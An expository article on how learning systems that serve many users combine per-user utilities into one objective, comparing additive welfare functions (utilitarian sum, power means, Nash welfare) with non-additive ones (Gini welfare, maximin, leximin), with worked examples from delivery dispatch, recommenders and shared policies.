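# Additive and Non-Additive Objectives for AI Systems That Serve Many Users

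## Users, policies and utilities: the setting

A learning system often serves many people at once, and what suits one of them may not suit another. To train it, its designers still need a single score, called the objective, to rank the ways it could behave. They can build this score additively, by scoring the result for each user separately and adding up the scores. Or they can score the whole pattern of results across users, so that the objective can depend directly on, for example, the gap between the best-served and worst-served users. This choice is older than machine learning, since economists and philosophers also face it when they ask how the good of a society depends on the good of its members.

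*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with an imaginary logistics company. The company trains a dispatching system to complete as many deliveries as it can, and total deliveries rise. Within days, customers in some districts complain that their service is worse than before, and further training does not help. When the engineers raise the reward for deliveries to those districts, the system neglects other districts instead.

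In 2016 critics accused Amazon of leaving certain minority neighbourhoods out of its same-day delivery area. The company pointed to the low concentration of paying members there and the distance from its warehouse. *Same-Day Delivery with Fair Customer Service* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) recounts the dispute and simulates two regions equally far from the depot, one sending about 100 requests a day and the other about 400. With three vans and an objective of serving as many requests as possible, the learned policy served 62% of requests in the dense region and 5% in the sparse one. A second policy, trained with half the weight on the service rate of whichever region fared worse, served 47% and 46%, but made 6.2% fewer deliveries in total. By those rates, the dense region lost about 1.4 deliveries for each one the sparse region gained.

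With five vans, the first policy was far less lopsided (78% and 59%), so the neglect was largely due to a shortage of vans. Chen and colleagues designed the geography to produce a conflict, so their figures are weak evidence of how common such conflicts are. A more even result can also come with a smaller loss in overall performance. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2019) compared two traffic-light controllers at a simulated eight-lane intersection, one that minimised the average wait and one that also considered how waits were distributed across lanes. The average wait was about 1.5% longer with the second controller (427.05 time steps, up from 420.72), but the waits were much more even.

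### From rewards to a policy

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. The dispatcher's policy takes in the state of the day (the hour, the position of the vans, the address on the newest request) and returns an action, such as refusing the request or giving it to the second van. It may instead return probabilities over actions. After each action, the system receives a reward, a number the designers assign to what happened, such as 1 for an accepted delivery and 0 for a refusal. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, often with later rewards discounted.

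Fan and colleagues record each user's reward separately, so each step yields a list with one number per user. A user's utility is the sum of their rewards over the run. Since requests, traffic and the policy's own random choices vary from run to run, designers usually work with expected utility, the average over this randomness. A policy's utility profile is the list (u₁, …, uₙ) of the n users' utilities under that policy.

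"Utility" has a broader meaning in the older literature. In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) use it to mean how good a person's whole life is from that person's own point of view, including health, liberty and relationships. A count of parcels captures little of that, and if the count is a poor measure of utility, no method of combining counts will correct it.

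Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error. One of the earliest methods is REINFORCE, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, derives in full. The policy's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, θ. The program runs the policy, records each state s and action a, adds up the rewards that followed into a return G, and then adjusts θ:

θ ← θ + η · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

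Here π(a | s) is the probability of the action in that state, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move θ to make the action more likely. The step size η is small, and b is a baseline, typically an estimate of the usual return from that state. The update makes the action more likely if the return was above b and less likely if it was below. Over many runs, the average return rises.

Suppose the dispatcher accepts an order from a remote farm. The van is away for an hour in which it could have served four flats in the centre, so the return falls below the baseline, and the update makes the dispatcher a little less likely to accept such an order again. After thousands of repetitions, the farm gets no deliveries. Nobody chose this outcome, and because G is a total, it doesn't show which users received nothing.

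### Why the list must become one number

REINFORCE scales its step by a single number, which a list of utilities does not provide. Other methods, including the one Chen and colleagues used, estimate the return that follows each possible action and take the action with the largest estimate, so any two estimates must be comparable. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) point out in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that lists of utilities rank policies only partially, because one policy may be better for one user and another policy better for a second user. In an example from Fan and colleagues, there are two users and two policies, with profiles (10, 0) and (4, 4). Neither policy is at least as good as the other for both users, so the profiles alone do not determine which to choose.

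A human planner could look over a menu of such policies and pick one. Weng observes that an autonomous system must apply one solution without this step, and that the menu may be too long to compute. The system therefore needs a rule for turning the profile into a number. Economists call such a rule a welfare function. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026), for example, applies a welfare function to the participants' expected discounted rewards and optimises the result. Murphy also discusses the much broader "reward hypothesis", which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Murphy notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by a goal. Even if it is true, it does not specify how to combine many people's results into one signal.

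The easiest way to combine users' utilities is a weighted sum, which explains the engineers' trouble in the delivery story. Fan and colleagues tested it on a simulated taxi that could carry one passenger at a time between several pairs of places, with a separate reward for each pair. They searched a grid of weights for the best set. The weighted-sum policy earned the highest total reward of the methods compared, mostly from the closest trips, but it did not earn rewards on every route under any set of weights. For any given weights, one route gives the most weighted reward for the time it takes, so the highest-scoring plan is to keep driving that route, and changing the weights only changes which route it is.

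### One policy for everyone, or one for each

The available utility profiles depend on how finely a policy can distinguish between users. A shared policy applies to all users and cannot be set separately for each. A speech recogniser comes close to this, since the same model transcribes every caller. A change that improves the model for one accent may worsen it for another, and designers who choose a candidate model must accept its whole utility profile.

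A recommendation feed comes closer to a personalised policy, which can treat each identified user separately. The software can identify whose account is open and show chess to one person and football to another. Its designers in effect choose a separate treatment aᵢ for each user i, and if nothing else connects the users, uᵢ depends on aᵢ alone. The standard model is the contextual bandit, in which a system observes a context, picks an action and receives a reward that depends on both. Murphy's examples are an advertising system that picks an ad to suit the page a person is reading, and a clinical trial in which the context is the patient's features and the action is the treatment. Without the context, the problem is an ordinary bandit, and the designers must look for the one action that does best on average.

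Real systems fall between the two. A speech recogniser receives the user's voice as input, and a large enough model may adjust to the accent, in which case improving it for one group need not make it much worse for another. A system can also learn more about its user. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models generative AI tools that can question users before responding, which reveals some of each user's features. It examines how the best questions and the best responses change with the designer's notion of welfare.

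The dispatcher has every customer's address and could follow a different rule for each street, but a van on its way to the farm is unavailable to customers in the centre. When users share the same vans, a decision for one can affect the others, even if the dispatcher knows who each user is.

### Putting users on a common scale

Adding utilities assumes that a one-unit gain to one person is as large as a one-unit gain to another. Utility is ordinal if it only ranks options, and cardinal if it also records how strongly a person prefers one option to another. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* explains the distinction with three options, x, y and z. Ordinal utility can place x above y and y above z, but it cannot show which of these two preferences is stronger. A sum needs cardinal utility, and it also needs the strengths of preference to be comparable between people.

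Whether utilities can be compared between people is an old dispute. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose work founded modern social choice theory, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most people in the field have since moved past the pessimism that Arrow's results first inspired and study the trade-offs between workable procedures. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2020) rejects the strict claim that social choice requires comparisons of welfare between people, but defends a broader version of it. In practice, a designer of a learning system who adds up users' rewards has already made such a comparison, knowingly or not.

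The plain sum requires what Blackorby and colleagues call cardinal unit comparability. This condition allows each person's utility uᵢ to be replaced by aᵢ + b·uᵢ, where the starting point aᵢ may differ from person to person but the positive factor b must be the same for everyone. Suppose two policies give two users utilities of (10, 0) and (4, 4). The sums are 10 and 8, so the first policy wins. Adding 100 to the second user's utility under both policies changes the sums to 110 and 108, and the first policy still wins. Multiplying the second user's original utilities by ten instead gives (10, 0) and (4, 40). The sums are then 10 and 44, so the second policy wins, although nothing has changed in either person's life.

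Multiplying a user's utilities by ten has the same effect on a sum as multiplying that user's weight by ten, so a sum has no neutral, unweighted form until someone has fixed the units. A second simulation by Fan and colleagues shows how sharply a learned policy can respond to a change of units. An agent gathered gold, gems and swords, with a separate reward for each. These rewards represent resources rather than the people in the delivery example, but the arithmetic is the same. Trained on a weighted sum, the agent tended to neglect swords. When the researchers rescaled the value of swords to 50, it gathered swords and ignored gems. An agent trained on the product of the three totals kept roughly the same mix in both cases, so not every welfare function is this sensitive to units.

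The same thing can happen when both units look reasonable. In the three-van simulation by Chen and colleagues, the first policy made 248.5 deliveries a day and the second 233.1, so a sum of deliveries favours the first. If instead each region counts as one user, and its utility is the share of its requests that the vans serve, the sums are 0.67 and 0.93, which favours the second. Both objectives are sums, but switching from deliveries to shares stretches the sparse region's scale fourfold relative to the dense region's, because the sparse region sends a quarter as many requests. Some problems that seem to come from adding utilities may therefore come from the choice of unit.

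Objectives that depend on the whole distribution also have this problem. Identifying who is worst off requires comparing people's levels of utility as well as their gains and losses, so the starting points aᵢ must match too. Blackorby and colleagues call this stronger assumption cardinal full comparability.

Once the users' utilities are on a common scale, designers still have to decide how the objective will use them. It can score each user separately, so that the value of delivering one more parcel to the farm depends only on how well the vans already serve the farm. If it scores all the users together, that value may also depend on how well the vans serve the flats in the centre. How does each choice affect the policy that training produces, and when can a company work out the best treatment of one customer without looking at the others?

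## What makes an objective additive or non-additive

An objective can be additive even if its formula contains no plus sign. Multiplying two users' utilities looks nothing like adding them, yet it puts profiles in the same order as adding their logarithms, because log(u₁ × u₂) = log u₁ + log u₂ and a larger number always has a larger logarithm. A designer who searches for the best profile will find the same one with either formula. What matters is therefore the ranking. An objective is additive if some sum of per-user terms, each depending on one user's utility alone, ranks every pair of profiles as the objective does. (This concerns profiles that are already settled. When outcomes depend on chance, taking the logarithm before or after averaging can lead to different choices.)

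### Three classes of objective

The simplest additive objective is the utilitarian sum, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. An extra unit of utility raises the sum by one, no matter which user receives it.

Designers can also transform each user's utility before adding, which gives f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ), where f is continuous and increasing. Blackorby and colleagues call rankings of this form generalised utilitarianism. If f flattens out as utility grows, an extra unit counts for more when it goes to a user who has less. With the square root, for example, raising a user from 2 to 3 adds 0.32, while raising one from 10 to 11 adds 0.15. Philosophers call this idea prioritarianism. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2022) defines it as a sum in which f is strictly increasing and concave (no unit adds more than the one before it). Each user may also have a separate function fᵢ,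 as in a weighted sum, where fᵢ(uᵢ) = wᵢuᵢ. The objective is still additive, but users are no longer interchangeable.

An objective is population-level if no such sum can represent it. The easiest example to check is maximin, which ranks profiles by the utility of the worst-off user. Suppose that f₁(u₁) + f₂(u₂) represented maximin for two users. Maximin ranks (1, 1) and (1, 2) as equally good, since the worst-off user has 1 in both, so f₂(1) and f₂(2) would have to be equal. But maximin also ranks (2, 2) above (2, 1), so f₂(2) would have to be larger than f₂(1), which is a contradiction. In the earlier simulation, the more even delivery policy came from another population-level objective, which put half its weight on whichever region fared worse.

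### Power means and Nash welfare

Most of the welfare functions that appear in fair machine learning belong to one family, the power means. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, gives the general formula for utilities that are not negative:

Mₚ(u) = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The designer chooses p. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, which ranks profiles the same way as the utilitarian sum when the number of users is fixed. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n), which is Nash welfare. As p falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches the smallest utility, which is the maximin objective.

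Suppose option A gives two users utilities of 2 and 10, and option B gives them 3 and 6. A has the higher average, 6 to 4.5, and slightly higher Nash welfare, 4.47 to 4.24. B has the higher harmonic mean (p = −1), 4.00 to 3.33, and is also better under maximin, 3 to 2. The preferred option switches from A to B as p falls below about −0.2. By lowering p, a designer can thus give the worst-off user much more priority than the utilitarian sum does while staying within the power-mean family.

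Every power mean with a finite p is additive in its ranking, meaning that it ranks outcomes the same way as a sum with one term per user. Dividing by n and taking the root add no information about individual users, so they can be dropped. This leaves a sum of powers if p is positive, a sum of logarithms if p is 0, and the negative of a sum of powers if p is negative. Only the limits, the smallest and the largest utility, cannot be written this way. For Nash welfare, the p = 0 case, the equivalence holds only if every utility is above zero, because a single zero makes the whole product zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

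Machine-learning systems often record losses, such as error rates, instead of utilities. Cousins points out that minimising a power mean of losses is generally not the same as maximising a power mean of corresponding utilities. Suppose one speech recogniser has error rates of 0% and 50% for two groups, and another has 30% for both. The first has the higher Nash welfare when applied to accuracies (1 × 0.5 = 0.50, against 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), but the second has the lower sum of squared error rates (0.18, against 0.25). The two objectives favour different recognisers even though both are additive and both penalise inequality.

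### Which objectives favour equality

Economists usually use the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle to test whether a welfare function favours equality. Under this principle, moving utility from a better-off user to a worse-off one makes the profile better. In the form used in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020), the users have utilities uᵢ > uⱼ, and the amount moved, ε, is positive but smaller than the difference between them. The transfer changes the utilities to uᵢ − ε and uⱼ + ε, so the total stays the same and the gap shrinks.

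Moving one unit from the better-off user to the worse-off user in option A changes the utilities from (2, 10) to (3, 9). The utilitarian sum stays at 12, so it satisfies only a weak version of the principle, which requires that such a transfer never makes things worse. The product rises from 20 to 27, so Nash welfare satisfies the full version. So does any sum of f(uᵢ) with strictly concave f, because the worse-off user's term gains more than the better-off user's term loses. Within the power-mean family, this covers every finite p below 1. Maximin satisfies only the weak version, since a transfer between two users who are both above the minimum leaves its score unchanged.

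Some fair objectives are therefore additive, though the field's vocabulary can obscure this. Fan and colleagues, for example, contrast weighted sums with "nonlinear" welfare functions, and their main example of a nonlinear function is Nash welfare. Nash welfare is nonlinear because equal increases in one user's utility do not add equal amounts to the score. It is still additive, because its ranking can be split into one term per user, and those terms need not be linear. Fan and colleagues note that the logarithm of Nash welfare is the "proportional fairness" objective, a sum of logarithms that engineers use to share out network capacity.

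The Pigou–Dalton principle does not settle the choice between A and B either, because it covers only transfers that preserve the total. In going from A to B, the worse-off user gains 1 and the better-off user loses 4, so the total falls from 12 to 9. Objectives that satisfy the principle can differ on how large a loss is acceptable.

### Gini welfare and the third user

Gini welfare favours equality by a different route. It sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum:

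G(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎

Here u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility, u₍ₙ₎ is the highest, and the weights are positive and decrease from the lowest utility to the highest. Siddique and colleagues show that equal weights give the utilitarian approach and that putting nearly all the weight on the lowest utility gives maximin. They also give a second way to compute the score, which is to try every assignment of the weights to the users and keep the lowest weighted sum. For option A with weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the two assignments give 4 and 8, so the score is 4.

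Those weights come from a standard version. Blackorby and colleagues describe a family of Gini rules in which the user ranked i-th from the top has weight i^δ − (i − 1)^δ before rescaling. δ is at least 1, and larger values give more priority to the worst off. At δ = 2, the weights from the top down are 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the rule corresponds to the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. Dividing by the total gives weights, from the worst off up, of 3/4 and 1/4 for two users, or 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 for three. The score equals the average utility multiplied by one minus the Gini index. For option A, the average is 6 and the index is 1/3, so the score is again 4.

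The formula for Gini welfare looks like a weighted sum, but its weights are attached to ranks, not people. A user's weight can therefore change when somebody else overtakes them, even if their own utility stays the same. *Rank-additive population axiology* (Pivato, 2018) uses "rank-additive" for a broad class of rules that includes both rank-weighted sums and generalised utilitarianism.

This can reverse a choice. With two users, Gini welfare gives option A a score of 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 10 = 4.00 and option B a score of 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 6 = 3.75, so A wins. Now add a third user who gets 5 under either option. The sorted profiles are (2, 5, 10) and (3, 5, 6), and the scores are:

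- A: 5/9 × 2 + 3/9 × 5 + 1/9 × 10 = 35/9, or about 3.89
- B: 5/9 × 3 + 3/9 × 5 + 1/9 × 6 = 36/9, or 4.00

B now wins, although the choice does not affect the third user. With two users, the worse-off user's weight was three times the better-off user's, so the worse-off user's gain of 1 did not outweigh the better-off user's loss of 4. The third user ranks between them, which raises the ratio to five to one, so the gain now outweighs the loss.

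The reversal can also happen without switching to a new set of weights. Suppose there are always three users, the weights stay at 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, and only the third user's utility changes, remaining equal under both options. B wins if that utility is between 2.5 and 6.5, and A wins if it is lower or higher. For example, A wins when the third user's utility is 1, because that user then ranks below both of the others, whose weights have the same three-to-one ratio as in the two-user case. The following table compares four objectives, with A's score first in each pair.

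| Objective | Two users | Third user at 5 | Third user at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | A (12 to 9) | A (17 to 14) | A (13 to 10) |
| Nash welfare | A (4.47 to 4.24) | A (4.64 to 4.48) | A (2.71 to 2.62) |
| Gini welfare | A (4.00 to 3.75) | B (3.89 to 4.00) | A (2.33 to 2.22) |
| Maximin | B (2 to 3) | B (2 to 3) | Tie (1 to 1) |

The sum of logarithms ranks profiles in the same order as Nash welfare. With two users, A has the higher sum, 3.00 to 2.89. A third user who gets 5 adds log 5, about 1.61, to each sum, making them 4.61 and 4.50, so the difference between them doesn't change.

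Additivity also affects whether a company can evaluate plans in stages. Suppose the first two users live in one district, and the company summarises their utilities as a single number before comparing plans. A natural summary is what Blackorby and colleagues call representative utility, the level that would be as good as the actual utilities if everyone in the group had it. Under Gini welfare, the district's representative utility is 4 for option A and 3.75 for option B. If the company gives both residents that utility and adds the third user at 5, it compares (4, 4, 5) with (3.75, 3.75, 5) and chooses A, by 4.11 to 3.89. With the original utilities it would have chosen B. Nash welfare never produces this conflict, because replacing some of the utilities with their geometric mean leaves the product unchanged. Blackorby and colleagues show that requiring such replacements to make no difference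 also leads to an additive objective.

### Separability and the Debreu–Gorman theorem

Gini welfare fails separability, the condition that users whom a choice does not affect have no bearing on which option is better. Suppose that each user in some group gets the same utility under two options. Separability requires that changing these users' utilities, while keeping each user's utility the same under both options and leaving everyone else's alone, does not change the ranking of the two options. Whether morality demands separability is disputed.

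Every additive objective is separable, because an unaffected user contributes the same term to both scores and the terms cancel. The converse is harder to prove, and it needs further conditions. It goes back to the economists Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman, and in particular to Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, and to Gorman's 1968 work on overlapping groups of variables. In the version that Blackorby and colleagues prove, there are at least three users and the ranking covers all possible profiles. The ranking can be represented by a sum f(u₁) + … + f(uₙ), with f continuous and increasing, if and only if it satisfies four conditions:

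- Continuity: small changes in utilities do not cause jumps in the ranking.
- Anonymity: swapping the utilities of two users makes no difference.
- Strong Pareto: a change that helps at least one user and harms nobody is an improvement.
- Separability.

Nash welfare for three users illustrates how a ranking with these properties can be written as a sum. An increase in the third user's utility from 1 to 2 serves as the measuring step. An equally valuable step for the first user, starting from 1, also goes to 2, because 2 × u₂ × 1 = 1 × u₂ × 2. The first user's next two steps go from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8. The second user's utility cancels each time, so it does not affect the size of the steps, as separability requires.

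The same procedure marks out steps for the second user. One step for the first user is worth one step for the third, which is worth one step for the second, so the ranking depends only on the total number of steps. Each step doubles a user's utility, so the number of steps from 1 is the base-2 logarithm of that utility, and the total is a sum of logarithms. Other separable rankings space the steps differently. Continuity ensures that matching steps exist, at least within the available range, and that they can be made as fine as necessary for the proof.

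The proof uses the third user to compare the other two, and the theorem fails with only two users. Blackorby and colleagues note that strong Pareto already implies separability in that case, because holding one user fixed leaves only the other's gain or loss. Two-user Gini welfare therefore meets all four conditions, but it is not a sum. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, a small gain for the user at 1 in the profile (1, 2) is worth three times the same gain for the user at 2. In the profile (2, 3), a gain at 2 is likewise worth three times a gain at 3. In a sum, the value of a gain would depend only on the utility of the user who receives it, so a gain at 1 would have to be worth nine times a gain at 3, but under Gini welfare it is worth only three times as much in the profile (1, 3).

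Debreu's own version does not require anonymity. *On Conditional Chisini Means and Risk Measures* (2022) restates the result that a complete, continuous and separable ranking can be represented by a sum of functions, one for each entry in the list and possibly all different, if at least three entries affect the ranking. That sum is unique except for its unit and its zero point. The ranking therefore determines the shape of each user's term, so a designer who accepts the conditions cannot make the terms more or less concave without changing at least one choice.

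A less obvious condition is that the ranking must cover every combination of utilities, including those no policy could bring about. *The Separability Theorems* (2017), a chapter of *Weighing Goods*, warns that the published proofs depend on a significant assumption that may be objectionable in some contexts. A welfare function with an explicit formula can rank imaginary profiles, but an observer who sees only a system's choices has less evidence. Choosing B over A is consistent with maximin, but also with the harmonic mean, which is additive. Showing that an objective is non-additive requires a pattern of choices, such as a reversal when an unaffected user's utility changes.

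Machine-learning papers often use the name Debreu–Gorman for a stronger result, that f must be a logarithm or a power. Cousins and *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) both do this. The stronger result needs one more condition, independence of common scale, which requires that multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. Without this condition, f could be −e^(−u), for example. That objective ranks B above A when utility is measured in parcels, but A above B when it is measured in hundreds of parcels. If an objective meets this condition and at least the weak version of the Pigou–Dalton principle, p can be at most 1.

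Cousins concludes from results like these that the power means are effectively the only reasonable family. This conclusion depends heavily on separability, the condition that excludes Gini welfare with weights that sum to one. That form of Gini welfare is continuous, treats users alike, rises when anyone gains, keeps its ranking when all utilities are rescaled together, and satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle.

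The theorem also does not specify who or what the entries in the list represent. Cousins applies welfare functions to groups, where each group's entry is the average over its members, and an objective that is additive across groups may not be additive across people. Suppose a company multiplies the total utilities of two districts, each with two residents. Dana lives in the first district, and Eli lives in the second with a neighbour whose utility is always 2. One plan gives Dana 1 and Eli 4, and another gives them 2 each. If Dana's neighbour has 0, the products are 1 × 6 = 6 and 2 × 4 = 8, so the second plan scores higher. If Dana's neighbour has 3, the products are 4 × 6 = 24 and 5 × 4 = 20, so the first plan scores higher. The ranking of the plans therefore depends on the utility of Dana's neighbour, even though neither plan affects either neighbour.

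### Leximin: separable but not a sum

Leximin extends maximin by breaking ties. It first compares the worst-off users in two profiles. If their utilities are equal, it compares the second worst off, and so on. Two profiles count as equally good only if they contain the same utilities in some order.

Unlike maximin, leximin is separable. It sorts each profile's utilities from lowest to highest and ranks the profiles by the first entry where the lists differ. An unaffected user adds the same number to both lists, which cannot change the ranking. For example, if profile A has utilities 2 and 10 and profile B has 3 and 6, leximin ranks B above A because 3 is larger than 2. B still ranks higher if a third user gets 5 in both profiles. If the third user gets 1 instead, the lists are (1, 2, 10) and (1, 3, 6), and leximin ranks B higher based on the second entry, while maximin ties the two profiles.

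Leximin also satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto, but no sum can represent it because it is not continuous. It ranks (2, 10) above (2, 3), since the lowest utilities are equal and 10 is larger than 3. If the 2 in the second profile increases at all, even to 2.001, the ranking reverses, although the other user has 10 in the first profile and only 3 in the second. No score, additive or not, can represent leximin over all real-valued profiles. Tarsney and Thomas also note that a ranking can be separable without being additive. Additivity rules out giving one consideration infinite priority over another, and leximin gives such priority to the worse off.

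The exception has little practical importance if utilities are whole numbers, such as parcels delivered. With three users, summing −4^(−u) over the users, where u is each user's utility, reproduces leximin exactly. Losing one parcel at the lowest level where two profiles differ lowers the total by more than any gains at higher levels can raise it. A designer who wants leximin for parcel counts can therefore use an additive objective that penalizes low counts very steeply, although the differences between scores soon become too small for a computer to handle reliably as the counts rise.

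### Objectives that are not functions of utility

All the objectives above depend only on the utility profile, but some goals designers set depend on other facts about the outcome. Suppose a news service has two readers who would each be equally satisfied with either of two stories. The profile is (5, 5) whether the service shows them the same story or different ones. Any function of utilities therefore scores the two policies equally, but an objective that rewards diversity across the audience scores showing different stories higher.

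Blackorby and colleagues call a ranking welfarist if it compares options only by the utilities they produce. One axiom behind this approach, Pareto indifference, is that two options are equally good if everyone is equally well off under both. A reward for audience diversity violates this axiom, so the Debreu–Gorman theorem doesn't apply to it in terms of utilities. The welfare functions above cannot express it either.

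A service could measure how varied each reader's own feed is and add up the results. This objective is a sum over users, with each term depending on one reader alone. Polarisation, meaning how far opinions spread across an audience, doesn't split up this way. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1 and the service measures polarisation by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Moving one reader out of ten from 0 to 1 raises the variance from 0 to 0.09 if the other nine are at 0, but lowers it from 0.09 to 0 if they are at 1. The same change in one reader's opinion can therefore increase or reduce polarisation, depending on what the other readers think.

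Blackorby and colleagues defend Pareto indifference on the condition that utility covers everything of value to a person. If living in a polarised society makes people's lives worse, a broad enough measure of utility would include that harm. One reader's utility would then depend on what the service shows to others, even if the objective were the plain sum of everyone's utilities.

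## When one user's best treatment depends on the other users

Suppose a news service can choose a separate feed for each reader, and no reader's utility depends on what anyone else sees. With an additive objective, the service has to solve

max over a₁, …, aₙ of [f₁(u₁(a₁)) + … + fₙ(uₙ(aₙ))]

where aᵢ is the feed for reader i. Each feed appears in only one term, so the largest possible total is the sum of the largest possible terms. The service can solve one small problem per reader without ever comparing two readers. If a thousand people join, the total gains a thousand terms, but the old terms stay as they were and nobody's best feed changes.

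In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) describe an idealised recommender that knows exactly how much each user would like each item and aims to maximise total utility. It does best by matching every user with their favourite item. They call this matching "fully local" because the decision for one user doesn't depend on the decision for another.

Real recommenders have to estimate each person's tastes, partly from other people's behaviour, so a new reader's clicks can change somebody else's feed by changing the estimate of that person's tastes. Those clicks don't change which feed would be best for that person, and the result above concerns only the best feed.

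### When additivity makes no difference

This result doesn't require additivity if outcomes are certain. Suppose the first reader's two possible feeds would give utilities of 2 and 3, and the second reader's would give 6 and 10. The service can produce four profiles: (2, 6), (2, 10), (3, 6) and (3, 10). Earlier, the welfare functions ranked (2, 10) and (3, 6) differently. That difference doesn't affect the choice here, because (3, 10) is at least as good for both readers as every other profile.

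The same argument works for any number of users. If each user's utility depends only on their own treatment, giving everyone their personal best produces a profile that no user could improve on. Every strictly increasing welfare function, one that rises whenever somebody gains and nobody loses, ranks that profile first. Gini welfare is strictly increasing, so it splits into separate problems here just as the utilitarian sum does. Maximin is not strictly increasing, since it ranks (3, 6) and (3, 10) equally. Giving everyone their best is still optimal under maximin, but a system could also leave the second reader with the worse feed without lowering its score.

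A non-additive objective can change a user's best treatment only if users' interests conflict, outcomes are uncertain, or the objective can fall when someone gains. Uncertainty alone can make one user's best treatment depend on the others if the objective scores each possible outcome for all users together, then averages the scores.

Some measures of inequality do fall when someone gains. *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (Ai, Wu and Zhang, 2026) lists several that a policymaker might try to reduce, including the Gini index and the ratio of the 90th percentile of incomes to the median. Of the four profiles above, (3, 6) has the lowest Gini index, at 0.17, against 0.27 for (3, 10). A service that minimised the index would give the second reader the worse feed without helping the first. If the first reader could also reach 10, the service would give the second reader the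 better feed. Gini welfare avoids this because it also depends on the average. The higher average of (3, 10) outweighs its higher index, so its Gini welfare is 4.75, against 3.75 for (3, 6).

A penalty on polarisation can have a similar effect. Boutilier and colleagues think that whether such a penalty is needed depends on the content. They see no problem if one group listens to electro-house and another to indie folk, but they are more concerned if large groups never see each other's views on an important civic question.

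### Sharing one policy

Users more often affect each other's treatment because their interests conflict, and this happens even when the objective is a plain sum of utilities. Suppose a speech recogniser has one setting, x, for all users, and each user's utility falls with the square of the distance between x and that user's ideal setting. The sum of utilities is highest when x is the average of the ideals. With three users at 0 and one at 8, the best setting is 2. If two more people with an ideal of 8 sign up, the best setting moves to 4, and the loss to each of the first three users rises from 4 to 16.

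This doesn't violate separability, which concerns only users whom a choice doesn't affect. The choice of x affects the newcomers, and each of them counts as much as each original user. In practice, the training data determine how much each group counts. If a company trains the recogniser on an average over recorded calls, and half the calls come from speakers with one accent, those speakers get half the weight, whatever their share of the customers.

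### Sharing a budget

The dispatcher's customers all depend on the same vans. Suppose the dispatcher has 12 van-hours a day to divide between a farm and a block of flats. The farm's utility from h₁ hours is log h₁, and the flats' utility from h₂ hours is 2 log h₂, using natural logarithms. The dispatcher wants to maximize the sum of the two utilities.

A standard method is to put a price λ on each van-hour and choose each customer's hours to maximise

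uᵢ(hᵢ) − λhᵢ

Once λ is fixed, the problem splits by customer again. The farm should get hours until one more would add less than λ to its utility, which happens at h₁ = 1/λ. The same rule gives h₂ = 2/λ for the flats. Together they use 3/λ hours, which equals 12 when λ = 1/4. The farm then gets 4 hours and the flats get 8.

Now a school joins, with utility 3 log h₃. At the old price the three customers would use 24 hours, so the price has to double to 1/2. The farm's hours fall to 2 and the flats' to 4, and the school gets 6. The farm's treatment depends on the other customers, but only through the price λ. A program that plans the farm's deliveries needs λ but no other information about the other customers.

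A price may not be enough to decide the allocation when users benefit only from whole units of the resource. Suppose five farms would each gain 1 from a whole van-hour and nothing from part of one, and the dispatcher has three hours. At any price below 1, all five farms should get an hour, and above 1, none should. At a price of exactly 1, serving a farm and not serving it are equally good, so the price doesn't determine which three to serve. The dispatcher could draw lots, which would give each farm a 3/5 probability of getting an hour.

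### Sharing a few policies

Regulatory approval can also be a scarce resource. An automated insulin pump has to pass a long review, and reviewing a separate policy for every patient would be impractical. In *Personalized Reinforcement Learning with a Budget of Policies*, Ivanov and Ben-Porat (2024) study how to serve n users with different reward functions using only k policies, where k is smaller than n. The objective is the utilitarian sum. They call the problem a represented Markov decision process, after the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

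The designer has to decide both what the k policies do and which user gets which policy. With 25 users and three policies, there are about 850 billion possible assignments, too many to check one by one. Ivanov and Ben-Porat alternate between two easier steps. They assign each user to the current policy that serves that user best, then train each policy on the sum of its assigned users' rewards. If training finds the best policy for each group, neither step can lower total utility, and they prove that the procedure reaches a local maximum. A different starting point may lead to a different local maximum, in which a user shares a policy with different people.

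In one test, each of 25 users wanted a different tile on a five-by-five grid, and a simulated character walked around collecting what was on the tiles. Shorter trips earned higher rewards. Welfare was 93.6 with one policy per user, above 90 with ten policies and above 85 with three. A common alternative trains one policy for everybody, groups users by how they fare under it, and then trains a policy for each group. It barely improved as the number of policies rose, because the first policy visited every tile and gave all users the same reward, which left no basis for grouping them.

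Sharing reduced welfare only slightly on this grid, but a small symmetrical grid is weak evidence that the same would hold for insulin pumps. The figures also measure overall welfare, so they could hide large losses for a few users. Ivanov and Ben-Porat acknowledge that a utilitarian objective may distribute rewards unevenly, and they leave fairer objectives to future work.

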